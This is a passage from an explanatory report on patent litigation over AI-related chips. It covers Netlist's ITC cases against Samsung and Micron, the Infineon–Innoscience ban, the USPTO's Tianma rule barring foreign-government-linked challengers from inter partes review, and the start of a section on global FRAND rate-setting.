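| August 2026 | 337-TA-1523 | Micron DDR5 modules | HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro | Micron took a licence in October 2026 |
| September 2026 | None opened by 1 October | Micron HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E | Nvidia, Google, Broadcom | Micron took a licence in October 2026 |

DDR5 modules are the main memory of current servers. Because Netlist named the companies that buy the memory, it could ask for a ban on their products too. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the second complaint covered Google's TPUs and Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. One of the two patents in that complaint concerns vertically stacked memory chips, and the other concerns a chip that relays signals within a memory module.

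Before the dispute, Samsung had a licence to Netlist's patents under a joint development agreement. Netlist ended the agreement, saying Samsung had repeatedly failed to supply memory at competitive prices. It sued Samsung in 2021, and Texas juries awarded it $303 million in 2023 and $118 million in 2024. Later rulings found several of the patents invalid, and both companies appealed, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics settles patent dispute with Netlist through 5-yr licensing deal* (2026).

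#### Whose American industry?

To show a domestic industry in HBM, Netlist relied partly on SK Hynix, a Korean rival of Samsung that had a licence to Netlist's patents. IPWatchdog's *Netlist Continues Enforcement Campaign Against Samsung DRAM Modules at ITC* (2025) reported that the complaint cited SK Hynix's $3.87 billion project to build an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. Netlist was therefore asking the ITC to block one Korean company's imports to protect an American industry that consisted partly of another's investments. Section 337 allows this because the domestic industry requirement depends on where a company spends its money, not on who owns it. An industry still "in the process of being established" also qualifies, which could matter because SK Hynix did not expect to open the plant until 2028.

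SK Hynix stood to gain if the ITC barred Samsung's HBM, but its American subsidiary resisted Netlist's subpoenas for documents and testimony. On 24 June 2026 Netlist requested court enforcement of the subpoenas. Samsung and the other respondents sided with SK Hynix, while the ITC's investigative staff supported Netlist. The judge agreed with Netlist in part, limiting the request to the components that Netlist counted as its domestic industry. On 28 July the ITC authorised its lawyers to go to court, according to its *Notice of Commission Determination to Authorize Judicial Enforcement of Subpoenas*.

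Netlist and Samsung announced their settlement nine days later, so the ITC never decided whether SK Hynix's spending was enough. The question will come up again, because few companies that own HBM patents make HBM in the United States.

#### Did Netlist owe Samsung a licence?

Samsung also relied on the RAND promise Netlist made at JEDEC. That promise covers only essential patents, so whether Netlist owed Samsung a licence depended on which of Netlist's patents the DDR5 and HBM standards require.

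On 31 December 2025, Samsung sued Netlist in Delaware under US antitrust law. Samsung claimed that Netlist had gained market power by getting its patents into the memory standards with a false promise of RAND licences. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), an appeals court accepted this kind of argument for cases where a patent owner deliberately makes a false promise and the standards body relies on it.

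In April 2026 the Department of Justice filed a statement in the Delaware case. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Again Pushes Back Against Antitrust Claims* (2026), the department mainly argued that a court should not presume a patent gives market power just because it is part of a standard, and that a patent owner does not violate antitrust law just by breaking a RAND promise. Samsung could still have won by proving deliberate deception, or sued for breach of contract. The companies settled before the court ruled on this.

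A RAND promise would not necessarily have prevented a ban. In 2013 the ITC granted Samsung an import ban against Apple even though Samsung had made a FRAND promise, and the ban was stopped only because the US Trade Representative overturned it. In 2026 Samsung itself needed the argument that Apple had used in that case.

#### The settlements

Published figures for Netlist's settlement with Samsung differ, probably because of Korean tax on royalties. Wang's *Samsung to pay Netlist up to US$897 million* (2026) gives the gross total over five years, which Fenwick, a law firm that worked on the deal, breaks down into $239 million upfront and up to $32.9 million a quarter. Irell & Manella's *Netlist Negotiates Settlement with Samsung Over Advanced Memory Technology* (2026) gives a total about 16% lower, $750 million, made up of about $200 million upfront and up to $27.5 million a quarter. Netlist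 can also buy up to $300 million of memory from Samsung each year, which restores the supply the two companies had quarrelled over.

On 4 September, the judge in the first case granted the request to end it, according to Patexia, a service that tracks court dockets. The Korea Herald's *US trade commission terminates Samsung chip patent probe following settlement with Netlist* (2026) reports that the ITC's notice ending the second case appeared on 2 November.

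When Samsung settled, a ban was still a long way off, with target dates of September 2027 for the first case and March 2028 for the second. In a footnote, the USITC called such long deadlines "regrettable" and blamed its heavy caseload. Nvidia now releases a new generation of accelerators about once a year, so a 20-month case can outlast the product that prompted it. However, an exclusion order also applies to later products that infringe the same claims.

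Samsung also promised to give Netlist information and documents for ITC cases against other companies over the next five years. Netlist filed its first ITC complaint against Micron the same month. It filed the second, over Micron's HBM, on 29 September (박, 2026, *넷리스트, 마이크론 HBM4 정조준…엔비디아·구글도 ITC 제소*). Micron ended the dispute in October by agreeing to pay $600 million, according to Law360's *Micron Ends Netlist IP Litigation With $600M, 5-Year License*.

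The Micron cases are good evidence that Netlist was after money. Micron is the only American company among the three main HBM makers, and a government trying to strengthen American chipmaking would hardly have targeted it. Netlist could use Section 337 against Micron because the law also covers American companies' imports, and Micron makes much of its memory in Asia. No state owned or funded Netlist's claims, although the US government filed comments in the first Samsung case. Nobody lost access to HBM, but the royalties may have made it slightly more expensive.

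### Washington's support for patent owners

Those comments are part of a wider effort by the second Trump administration to make it easier for patent owners to block infringing products. This has been difficult in ordinary courts since 2006, when the Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* that winning a patent case does not automatically bring an injunction. The owner must also show, among other things, that money could not repair the harm. Patent licensing firms struggle to show this because they have no product sales to lose. The ITC does not apply the *eBay* test, so these firms often go there instead.

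In June 2025 the Department of Justice and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) filed a joint statement in *Radian v. Samsung*, a Texas case over patents on computer storage. Radian Memory Systems, which makes no products, wanted a preliminary injunction to stop Samsung's sales before the trial. Ritti (2025), in *DOJ, USPTO statement of interest comes in Fortress-backed case*, noted that the investment firm Fortress backed the patents and that Radian's main address appeared to be a virtual office.

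The two agencies argued that damages for infringement are often hard to calculate, and that courts should give this more weight even when the patent owner makes no products. But the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained that the agencies took no position on whether Radian should get its injunction, and Samsung (2025) opened its reply with that point. RPX's *Motion Drawing US Government's Interest in Expanding Access to Injunctive Relief* (2025) reports that Radian withdrew its request within weeks, so the argument was never tested.

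In November 2025 the USPTO and the Department of Justice made a similar argument to the ITC in response to Netlist's first complaint. Their *Joint Comment on the Public Interest* argued that exclusion orders should be the default for proven infringement, with narrow exceptions, and that the ITC should settle infringement and validity before considering the public interest. It described the border as a place "where American innovation often confronts foreign imitation". The agencies stated in a footnote that they took no position on the facts or on whether Netlist should get an exclusion order. Netlist's chief executive, C.K. Hong, nevertheless said in Netlist's *USPTO and USDOJ File Public Interest Comment* (2025) that the agencies had acted "in support of Netlist's position" and that they had never before commented on the public interest in a Section 337 case.

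The agencies claimed that the ITC had refused exclusion orders only in extraordinary cases of public health or safety, but the best-known refusals do not fit that description very well. In 1979 the ITC declined to bar imported machines for grinding crankshafts because carmakers needed them to build fuel-efficient engines and the American supplier could not make enough of the machines. In 1980 it allowed imports of accelerator tubes for nuclear physics research. Only the third, a 1984 case about hospital beds for burn patients, was clearly about health.

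The 1979 decision would have helped Samsung, because HBM was so scarce that SK Hynix and Micron probably could not have replaced Samsung's share within a reasonable time. When the ITC opened Netlist's second case, it told the judge to gather evidence on the public interest, according to USITC's *Notice of Institution of Investigation*, so it seems to have thought the question worth asking. Because of the settlement, nobody knows whether a shortage of AI hardware would be enough to prevent a ban.

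The agencies filed another joint statement in February 2026, in a suit against Samsung by Collision Communications, another company without products. When it announced one such filing, the USPTO quoted its director, John Squires, as saying that injunctions "prevent ongoing and irreparable harm to innovators and the innovation economy".

The administration's policy favours patent owners over manufacturers, whatever their nationality, though officials sometimes justify it in nationalist terms. Radian, Netlist and Collision were all fighting Samsung, but patent owners sue Samsung so often that any government filing statements in their support will often find itself opposing Samsung. In October 2025 the Department of Justice also filed a statement that undercut antitrust claims by Disney, an American company, against InterDigital, a patent licensing company. If courts and the ITC adopted the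 administration's view, Apple, Google and Nvidia would face more bans too.

Netlist tried to turn its dispute with Samsung into a matter between states. In a press release that ValueTheMarkets republished as *Netlist Urges Strong USTR Action in Section 301 Investigation Into South Korea*, it argued that Samsung's infringement effectively subsidised Korean exports. It asked the US government to act, but settled with Samsung anyway.

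### The ban on Innoscience

Infineon's case against Innoscience, a Chinese company, resulted in a ban. Both companies make power chips from gallium nitride (GaN), a semiconductor that can replace silicon in some uses. These chips help convert electricity and do no computing. A data centre takes in alternating current at thousands of volts, but the core of a GPU needs direct current at about one volt, so the electricity must pass through several converters. A converter works by switching current on and off very rapidly. GaN transistors switch faster than silicon ones and waste less energy, so the converter gives off less heat and can use smaller coils and capacitors. In 2025 Nvidia listed both Infineon and Innoscience among the power-chip suppliers for its planned 800-volt data centres.

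Infineon asserted two patents at the ITC. In December 2025 the judge ruled for Infineon on claims 1 to 4, 6 and 17 of the '481 patent (lawyers refer to US patents by their last three digits). Innoscience had not shown that any of these claims was invalid. But the judge found no infringement of the '755 patent. Infineon's own products also did not meet the technical prong for that patent (USITC, 2026).

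On 7 May 2026 the Commission found a violation and issued a limited exclusion order and cease and desist orders, according to USITC's *Notice of the Commission's Final Determination Finding a Violation of Section 337* (2026). The exclusion order names four Innoscience companies, three in China and one in America. The Trade Representative did not disapprove, and on 7 July Infineon announced that the 60-day review had ended and the ban stood, according to Semiconductor Today's *US ITC's final determination on Infineon vs Innoscience upheld after review*.

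Innoscience also declared victory. It had redesigned its transistors, and it said the Commission had confirmed that its current products did not infringe and that it could keep importing them "without restriction", according to TrendForce's *Innoscience Claims ITC Ruling Victory, Confirms No Infringement for Current GaN Devices* (2026). The two companies' statements can both be true, because the ban applies only to infringing products.

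In November 2024 the ITC had already ordered a ban on some Innoscience products, in a case brought by the Californian company Efficient Power Conversion (EPC), and Innoscience responded with a new design then too. Semiconductor Today reported that China's patent office had upheld EPC's matching Chinese patents earlier that year. That review was an obvious opportunity for Beijing to use its patent system to protect Innoscience, if it had wanted to.

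Infineon and Innoscience are also in court in Germany and China. ip fray's *USITC orders import ban on Innoscience products* reports that a Munich court granted Infineon injunctions, while Innoscience sued Infineon in Suzhou, where Innoscience is based, over its own GaN patents. Infineon tried to move the Suzhou case to another Chinese court, but China's Supreme People's Court refused. A home court may favour a local company, but companies everywhere prefer to sue close to home.

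Infineon brought the ITC case in its own interest, to shut out a competitor. The ITC rejected half of the case even though the respondent, Innoscience, was Chinese. The US government let the ITC's order stand, as it nearly always does. Some older Innoscience chips can no longer enter the United States, but AI data centres can still buy its current chips and those of Infineon and several other suppliers.

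A ban on TSMC or Samsung would have been much harder to design around than the one on Innoscience, which had to change only one family of transistors. TSMC might have had to alter manufacturing steps it uses to make chips for hundreds of customers, and Samsung's customers would have had to test any redesigned HBM before they could put it beside their processors.

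## Can a state-owned chipmaker still challenge patents in the United States?

A company accused of infringing a patent can change its product, as Innoscience did, or try to get the patent cancelled. In the United States, companies usually seek cancellation through inter partes review at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). In March 2026 the office's director, John Squires, ruled that foreign governments may not use this procedure, either directly or through a company. A state-owned chipmaker can now get a review only if it proves that no government is behind its request.

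The ruling followed a dispute between Micron and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-backed Chinese memory maker. YMTC can still sue Micron for infringement in American courts, and has done so repeatedly.

### How inter partes review works

In an inter partes review, a challenger uses earlier patents or publications to argue to the patent office that a patented invention was obvious or not new. The challenger is often a company that the patent owner has already sued, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explained in another case involving Micron.

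The director may open a review only if the challenger is reasonably likely to defeat at least one claim of the patent. For years, directors left this decision to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the office's panel of judges. If a review opens, the board hears both sides and normally rules within a year. In December 2024, for example, Micron challenged all 20 claims of a YMTC patent. The board opened a review in July 2025 and found 15 of the claims invalid in July 2026, according to Patexia's *Micron Technology, Inc. et al. v. Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd*.

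A defendant can also challenge a patent in court, but it is harder to win there. The defendant must prove the patent invalid by "clear and convincing evidence", often to a jury with no technical training. Before the board, it only has to show that the patent is more likely than not invalid. Judges often pause an infringement suit during a board review, which saves the defendant the cost of a trial and weakens the patent owner's bargaining position. A company that cannot use the review procedure loses these advantages, while its opponent keeps them.

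The law limits how often a patent owner has to go through a review. A company sued by a patent owner has one year to ask for a review, and if it loses the review, it cannot raise the same arguments again in court. It could escape both limits by getting another company to file, so every petition must name all the real parties in interest, meaning those on whose behalf the challenge is really brought.

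FedEx sued Roambee over six patents. On the last day Roambee could have asked for a review, the chip designer Qualcomm challenged four of the patents without naming Roambee. FedEx objected, but the board let the challenges go ahead, according to ip fray's *FedEx can fight another day in Qualcomm dispute*.

### YMTC against Micron

YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that solid-state drives use to keep data when the power is off. AI data centres store training data and models on these drives, but NAND does not sit beside the accelerator as HBM does.

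According to the law professor Dennis Crouch in *Who Are You?* (2026), the partly state-owned Tsinghua Unigroup founded the chipmaker YMTC in 2016 with about $24 billion in state-backed investment. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. The Defense Department named YMTC a Chinese military company in January 2024.

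ip fray's *Yangtze Memory urges U.S. district court to lift stay* reports that the Entity listing effectively shut YMTC out of the American market for 3D NAND, which stacks memory cells in layers. In November 2023 YMTC sued Micron in California over eight 3D NAND patents, and in July 2024 it sued over 11 more.

Micron responded at the patent office, where by January 2025 it had filed 25 petitions for inter partes review and one for post-grant review, a similar procedure for newly granted patents. The California court then paused YMTC's suits. YMTC had objected that 3D NAND develops so quickly that delay would be especially harmful, but the court found no undue prejudice, as Docket Alarm's *Exhibit 1032 Yangtze v Micron* shows.

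YMTC used the same procedure to challenge two of Micron's NAND patents. Micron told the board that the Chinese government was using YMTC as a proxy to attack patents that stood in the way of its investments. The board opened the reviews anyway in June 2025. Jeffer Mangels Butler & Mitchell's *PTAB Hands Tied On National Security As Chinese Firm Targets Micron Patent* (2025) explains that the board had no guidance from the director on national security. The office had also told the board not to consider such factors if the patent owner had responded by 26 March 2025.

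The board also declined to decide whether YMTC should have named the Chinese government. Under *SharkNinja v. iRobot*, a 2020 precedent, the board could skip that question unless naming the missing party would have made the petition too late or barred it because of an earlier case.

Micron appealed to the director. While the appeal was pending, Squires took over as director and tightened the disclosure rules. In September 2025 he removed *SharkNinja*'s status as precedent. In October he revived a stricter rule from *Corning Optical* (2015), under which the board may consider a petition only if it names every real party in interest. Bloomberg Law's *Micron Gets Help From US Patent Office in China Chips Battle* (2025) connects a memorandum he sent that month with his next move against YMTC.

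On 10 November Squires ordered YMTC to explain why considering petitions from a company on the Entity List was "an appropriate use of the Office's limited resources". The order, USPTO's *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. Micron Technology, Inc* (2025), gave YMTC two weeks to respond in up to ten pages. YMTC replied that its listing was irrelevant to whether Micron's patents were valid, and that federal courts had already rejected Micron's attempts to "weaponize" the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Firm Tells Patent Chief Blacklisting Is Irrelevant* (2025).

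### The January 2026 decision

Squires cancelled both reviews on 15 January 2026 and refused the petitions because YMTC had not shown that it had named all the real parties in interest. In a footnote to USPTO's *Yangtze Memory Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Micron Technology, Inc* (2026), he wrote that the decision "does not rely on" YMTC's place on the Entity List.

Micron had submitted articles about Chinese state control of the chip industry, statements by US lawmakers and the Defense Department, and evidence that state-owned enterprises owned all of YMTC's parent company. The Chinese government had called YMTC a "state-owned enterprise". Squires found that Micron's evidence raised enough doubt to require an answer, and that YMTC had "spent its briefing arguing what it is not". He did not decide whether the Chinese government was a real party in interest.

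Under this reasoning, a private company on the Entity List could still have got a review if it had fully disclosed its owners. But Squires clearly had the list in mind, because he criticised YMTC for not explaining why it should be removed. He noted that he could also refuse a review because a petitioner was a sovereign.

YMTC could not fix the problem by adding the Chinese government to its petitions, because Squires held that an amended petition would count as a new one and the one-year limit had passed. When YMTC filed, the board did not usually insist on resolving such disputes. The office tightened the rule during the case, and YMTC lost under the stricter version. The next day, the office labelled the decision "informative" (IPWatchdog, *Squires Designates as Informative Director Review Decision on RPIs*, 2026), which made it guidance rather than binding precedent.

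### From the Postal Service to Tianma

Squires had left open whether a foreign government could ask for a review. Micron had argued that it could not, relying on *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service*, a 2019 Supreme Court case.

Return Mail, a small company, owned a patent on processing undeliverable post. The Postal Service got the patent office to cancel it through a procedure closely related to inter partes review. The Supreme Court ruled that the Postal Service had no right to request this review, because the law lets only "a person" do so, and courts presume that this word does not include the government. The Court also pointed out that federal agencies face less risk than other defendants in patent cases. For example, a patent owner cannot get an injunction or a jury trial against the US government.

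In June 2025 the board gave two reasons for not extending this ruling to YMTC. First, YMTC is a company, and federal law treats companies as persons regardless of who owns them. Second, the Supreme Court had relied on the US government's special position in patent law, and Micron had not shown that foreign governments had a similar one. The board reached the same conclusion that month in a case brought by TikTok. IPWatchdog's *PTAB Finds Return Mail Inapplicable to Alleged Chinese Control Over TikTok* (2025) reported the board's reasoning that a "person" had filed the petitions even if the Chinese Communist Party was a real party in interest.

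Squires rejected the board's view on 18 March 2026 in *Tianma Microelectronics v. LG Display*, and made his decision binding on the board. Tianma, a Chinese maker of displays, wanted to cancel a patent belonging to LG Display of South Korea. Mayer Brown (2026), the law firm that represented LG Display, sets out his reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. Only "a person" may ask for a review, and under *Return Mail* a US federal agency is not a person.
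2. Courts have interpreted "person" in other laws to exclude foreign governments too. If foreign governments could challenge US patents while the US government could not, the result would be an "unfair, asymmetrical predicament".
3. A government must not be able to avoid the ban by using a company. The office must therefore refuse a petition if a foreign government is a real party in interest, even if a company filed it.
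4. A patent owner needs only "some evidence" that a foreign government may be involved. The challenger must then prove that it has named every real party in interest, and that none is a foreign government or an entity that such a government has the ability to control.

LG Display's main evidence was Tianma's own disclosure, in a Texas lawsuit, that a Chinese state-owned enterprise held "10% or more" of its shares. The law firm Steptoe identifies the state-owned group behind Tianma as Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), an aerospace and defence conglomerate on the Entity List. Tianma submitted a declaration that the state-linked companies did not fund or control its petition. But Squires wanted documents, such as shareholder agreements, and Tianma had supplied none.

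The decision does not establish that Beijing was involved in the petition. The patent office's own summary is that Tianma failed to rebut LG Display's evidence (USPTO, 2026). This is more cautious than Kilpatrick Townsend's *USPTO to exclude entities partially owned by foreign governments*, which states that Squires "determined that a foreign government was an RPI", or real party in interest. Tianma had an ordinary commercial reason to attack a competitor's patent, and nobody had to show that a Chinese official told it to.

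The argument is weakest where it moves from governments to companies. *Return Mail* concerned an agency that filed in its own name, and the law requires a petition to name the real parties in interest without stating that each must be a "person". Squires filled this gap with the policy argument that letting a company file on a government's behalf would be a "ready recipe ripe for mischief". *When 10% Is Enough* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that Squires would have refused the review as a matter of discretion even if he had misread *Return Mail*.

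Twelve days later Squires applied the new rule to TikTok, which had challenged seven patents owned by Cellspin. TikTok had moved its US business into a new joint venture in January 2026, but Squires judged its ownership as of April 2024, when it filed the challenges. In USPTO's *TikTok Inc. v. Cellspin Soft, Inc* (2026), he noted that TikTok had submitted no evidence to rebut Cellspin's. He ended all seven reviews but did not decide whether the joint venture could file challenges in future.

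### Would the rule bar Intel or TSMC?

On paper, the rule also covers friendly governments. According to the patent office's summary, the decision "puts all sovereigns on equal footing". Several Western and Asian governments own shares in chip companies.

Government ownership does not automatically disqualify a company. Steptoe overstates the ruling when it summarises it as barring foreign governments "and entities they have a stake in". Squires wrote in the TikTok case that the size of a shareholding does not necessarily settle the matter, because the office must also consider control. But a large shareholding makes it easy for a patent owner to raise the issue, and the company then has to prove its independence.

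Intel could probably still petition the Patent Office to review patents, even though the US government, which *Return Mail* bars from doing so, owns about 10% of the company. The terms of that stake give the government little say in the company, and Intel could submit the document that sets them out. Tianma did not produce a document of this kind.

Taiwan's National Development Fund has long owned about 6% of TSMC and has a representative on its board. TSMC could argue that this does not amount to control. It would lose a lot if that argument failed, because it uses inter partes review against patent licensing firms, as it did against IP Bridge. Any such firm would have an obvious reason to bring up the Taiwanese government's shares.

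European and Japanese companies could have more trouble. The French and Italian governments together own more than a quarter of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics through a joint holding company. In 2024, a Japanese state-backed fund bought all of JSR, which makes light-sensitive chemicals for chip factories. If Squires treated JSR as he treated Tianma, JSR would probably be unable to prove that no government could control it.

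The known rulings that apply the rule so far, *Tianma* and *TikTok*, both concern companies with links to China. A company from an allied country would also have stronger evidence on its side. Squires found LG Display's evidence "particularly persuasive" partly because of the Entity List, which does not include companies such as JSR or STMicroelectronics. If he requires less proof from them than from Tianma, he will be applying a neutrally worded rule unequally.

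Another new policy openly favours companies that manufacture in the United States. In a memorandum of 11 March 2026, Squires announced that he would consider how far the accused products, and the patent owner's competing products, were made there. Kilpatrick Townsend notes that investment in American factories also counts. The policy should help Intel and TSMC, which has plants in Arizona, get reviews, and help Micron keep its own patents from being reviewed. These factors affect only the director's discretion, so an American factory would not help a company controlled by a foreign government get a review.

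### Why there has been no appeal

A challenger that is refused a review has almost no recourse. The law makes the director's decision on whether to open a review "final and nonappealable", as quoted in ip fray's *Federal Circuit tells petitioners that IPR denials are unreviewable* (2025). The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, can still intervene by issuing a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to perform a legal duty, but it does so only in exceptional cases. It rejected three requests for the writ on 6 November 2025 and three more on 24 February 2026.

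In February the Federal Circuit held that the director's precedents give challengers no property right in a review, so they could not claim that a change of policy had deprived them of due process, according to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Shoots Down Three More Mandamus Petitions Seeking to Curb USPTO Denial* (2026). One of the challengers appears to have been Kangxi, a Shanghai chip company that wanted reviews of patents owned by the American chipmaker Skyworks. Its case, *In re Kangxi Communication Technologies (Shanghai) Co., Ltd* (Federal Circuit, 2026), preceded the *Tianma* ruling.

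There is no public sign that YMTC, Tianma or TikTok has challenged the ban on foreign governments in court. Tianma may have had little reason to. LG Display challenged one of Tianma's patents in February 2026, and the case settled in June, according to GreyB's *LG Display Co., Ltd. et al. v. Tianma Microelectronics Co., Ltd*.

Squires made the rule by deciding a case, without the public consultation that a formal regulation normally requires. That let him act quickly, but a later director could drop *Tianma* as easily as Squires dropped *SharkNinja*.

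### Is the rule a good idea?

The case for the rule is partly about secrecy. Squires argued that foreign adversaries use "opaque investment structures" to gain influence over American intellectual property. If one state controls several companies, each could challenge the same patent in turn, and the patent owner could not invoke the limits on repeat challenges without knowing who controlled the companies. This is a good reason to make companies disclose their owners, but a weaker reason to refuse a review to a company that has disclosed them.

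Squires also claimed that companies on the Entity List have manipulated US patent proceedings to weaken American technology. According to Mayer Brown, he noted that these companies together would rank among the most frequent users of inter partes review in recent years. But companies mostly petition for review because someone has sued them. Large Chinese electronics companies attract many patent suits, so they would file many petitions even if their government took no interest. A petition also does little harm to the owner of a valid patent beyond the cost of defending it, since the board cancels only claims it finds invalid.

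Opponents of the rule argue that a patent's validity does not depend on who challenges it. YMTC told Squires that the public interest does not "wane or wax based on who facilitates removal of a bad patent". He answered that Congress had allowed only properly identified parties to file, and that bad patents could be challenged in other ways. YMTC can still argue in court, for instance, that Micron's patents are invalid, though it would have to meet the higher standard of proof.

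YMTC's argument is strong in its own case because the board had already opened reviews of both Micron patents, which means it thought YMTC had a reasonable chance of defeating at least one claim in each. Those patents remain in force against everyone, including American companies that might want to make similar memory. The *Tianma* ruling protected a South Korean company's patent from a Chinese competitor, so it benefited American industry indirectly at best.

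China could also retaliate against the rule by closing its own patent reviews to companies in which the US government owns shares, such as Intel.

The YMTC and *Tianma* decisions are much better evidence of state strategy than the import cases at the ITC. The Chinese state largely owns YMTC, although nobody has shown that the state directed the petitions. The director of the US patent office changed the rules on disclosure and eligibility within six months and gave national security as a reason. But the effect on AI hardware has been small, because a review can only cancel a patent, so refusing a review does not stop any shipments.

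### YMTC's own lawsuits

*Tianma* does not stop a state-owned company from owning US patents or suing over them, so YMTC can still sue Micron for infringement. Micron can ask the patent office to cancel YMTC's patents, but YMTC can no longer realistically ask it to cancel Micron's.

YMTC's Californian suits have made little progress. In 2026, when the first suit was more than two years old, YMTC asked the court to lift the pause. Micron's challenges had meanwhile produced mixed results. Both companies appealed one review decision, which suggests that each had lost part of it. YMTC dropped its appeal in June 2026 and Micron continued its own, according to the Federal Circuit's *Micron Technology, Inc. v. Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd* (2026).

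In June 2025 YMTC also sued in Washington, D.C., accusing Micron of "astroturfing", or disguising a corporate campaign as independent public concern, to get YMTC shut out of the American market. On 6 October 2025 it sued Micron and the distributor Avnet in Texas over eight more patents. Bloomberg Law's *Micron Sued Again by Chinese Competitor in Memory Patent Fight* (2025) reports that this suit covers both NAND and DRAM. AI accelerators use HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM chips, so the Texas case is more closely related to them than the Californian cases are.

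A day later Micron asked a court in California to rule on the same patents. In March 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, dismissed that request because YMTC had sued first, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Micron Declaratory Action Dismissed After YMTC Filed First* (2026). The court thus applied an ordinary procedural rule in favour of a company on the Entity List. Even if YMTC wins in Texas, it may get only money, because a company with hardly any American sales to lose would struggle to meet the *eBay* test for an injunction.

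YMTC has done better in Germany. In September 2026 a Munich court ruled that Micron had infringed two YMTC utility models, a kind of short-term patent that the German patent office registers without checking whether the invention is new. The court banned sales of the infringing products in Germany. TechNode's *Yangtze Memory wins first substantive injunction in 3D NAND patent fight* (2026) reports that Micron has appealed and is contesting the validity of both utility models.

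At about the same time, Micron sued YMTC over trade secrets. Micron alleges that YMTC hired away its engineers, obtained its NAND know-how from them and patented inventions that closely resembled their work at Micron. It also alleges that YMTC then used patents on former Micron employees' inventions to sue Micron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron lawsuit claims Chinese memory maker YMTC poached its engineers*. If Micron can prove this, it may be able to claim ownership of some of YMTC's patents.

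## Why are Europe and China fighting at the WTO over patents on standards?

Micron and YMTC are fighting over patents in the United States and Germany, and each court has ruled only on its own country's patents. In disputes over standard-essential patents (SEPs), some courts go further and use the owner's FRAND promise to set one worldwide royalty, even for patents that other countries granted. Lawyers call this global rate-setting.

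European companies such as Nokia and Ericsson own many of the patents on mobile phone standards, and Chinese companies make many of the phones. European industry therefore tends to benefit when worldwide royalties are high, and Chinese industry when they are low, although Huawei and ZTE now own large patent portfolios too.

The European Union has brought two WTO cases against China over patents on standards, DS611 and DS632. In DS611, the EU complained that Chinese courts were forbidding patent owners to sue abroad, and it won on appeal in July 2025. In DS632, which is still pending, it objects to Chinese courts setting worldwide royalties without the consent of both sides.

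### How a dispute over phone patents runs

A large telecom company may own thousands of patents that it has declared essential to 4G or 5G. Courts could not try them all, so a licence normally covers the whole portfolio worldwide. The owner sends a phone maker a list of patents, charts that match some of them to the standard, and a proposed royalty. The maker typically offers less. It can keep selling phones during the negotiation, so it has little reason to hurry.

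If the talks fail, the owner sues over a few of its strongest patents in a country whose courts readily ban infringing products, often Germany. A ban in one large market can be enough, because losing that market could cost the maker more than the licence would. The maker asks a court to set the terms, choosing one that it expects to favour low royalties. Each side wants its chosen court to rule first, so that it can negotiate from a stronger position.

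Companies that pay royalties often prefer Chinese courts. These courts have consistently set lower rates than European and American ones, according to *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance and national autonomy* (Syam, 2026), a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

A hypothetical phone maker sells 100 million phones a year, 25 million of them in China. The patent owner wants $1.00 a phone, and a court cuts this to $0.60.

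| Where the court's rate applies | Royalties per year | Maker's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the owner gets $1.00 on every phone) | $100 million | – |
| China only | $90 million | $10 million |
| The whole world | $60 million | $40 million |

The court sets the same rate in both cases, but the ruling is worth four times as much if it applies worldwide. A maker that expects a low rate from a Chinese court will therefore ask it to set a worldwide rate, and the patent owner will try to get a court elsewhere to rule first.

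### From London to Chongqing

The English courts did the most to establish global rate-setting. Unwired Planet, a licensing firm that had acquired patents from Ericsson, sued Huawei in England. Huawei was willing to take a licence only for British patents. In August 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that English courts could set the terms of a worldwide licence, and could ban Huawei's infringing products from Britain if Huawei refused those terms.

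The court based this on the promise that patent owners make to ETSI, the European standards body for telecoms. It treated the promise as a contract that phone makers can enforce. Companies in the industry normally sign worldwide licences, so the court reasoned that a FRAND licence would usually be worldwide too. In theory Huawei still had a choice, because it could have stopped selling the infringing products in Britain.

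Courts elsewhere took up the idea. Syam lists decisions in Paris, The Hague and California, and notes that China's Supreme People's Court has repeatedly confirmed that Chinese courts may set worldwide rates. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* reports that a court in Chongqing did so in 2023, over Nokia's objections, in a case between Nokia and the phone maker Oppo. *Unwired Planet* had let patent owners get a worldwide licence from one lawsuit, and the Chinese decisions gave phone makers a similar option.

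The choice of court can change the price of a patent licence by hundreds of millions of dollars. Around the end of April 2026, courts in England, Munich and Chongqing ruled within two days of each other on the terms of a single licence between Samsung and ZTE, according to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026). In this dispute, Samsung was paying the Chinese company.

The English judge started from ZTE's 2020 licence to Apple, adjusted the rate upwards and arrived at $392 million. He declined to use Samsung's licences with Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital as a guide, partly because the threat of sales bans had probably pushed up their price.

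The Munich court started from the total a phone maker should pay for all cellular patents, which it assumed was 8% of a phone's price, or $13.60 on an average phone costing $170. ZTE's share of the patents was 5.7%, or about $0.77 a phone. The court took off 30% because Samsung sells so many phones and added 10% for what it considered Samsung's poor conduct in the negotiations. This gave an upper limit of $798 million for the licence. After further discounts, the court said it would have set $640 million, about 63% more than the English figure. WilmerHale points out that the court cited no evidence for the 8%, although every later step depends on it.

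The Chongqing court combined the two methods. All three courts were applying the same FRAND promise, and they reached materially different totals.

Government policy also affected the price, although no government was a party. The English judge raised the rate partly because ZTE was under financial pressure from American sanctions when it made its deal with Apple. The Munich court later wrote that it should have taken 15% off the value of ZTE's portfolio, because the Chinese state gives companies incentives to file patents.

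### Orders not to sue abroad

While one court is setting a worldwide royalty rate, another may be about to ban the phones in question. The first court can try to prevent the ban with an anti-suit injunction, which forbids a party to start or continue a case in another country. The injunction does not bind the foreign court, but the court that issued it can penalise a party that disobeys.

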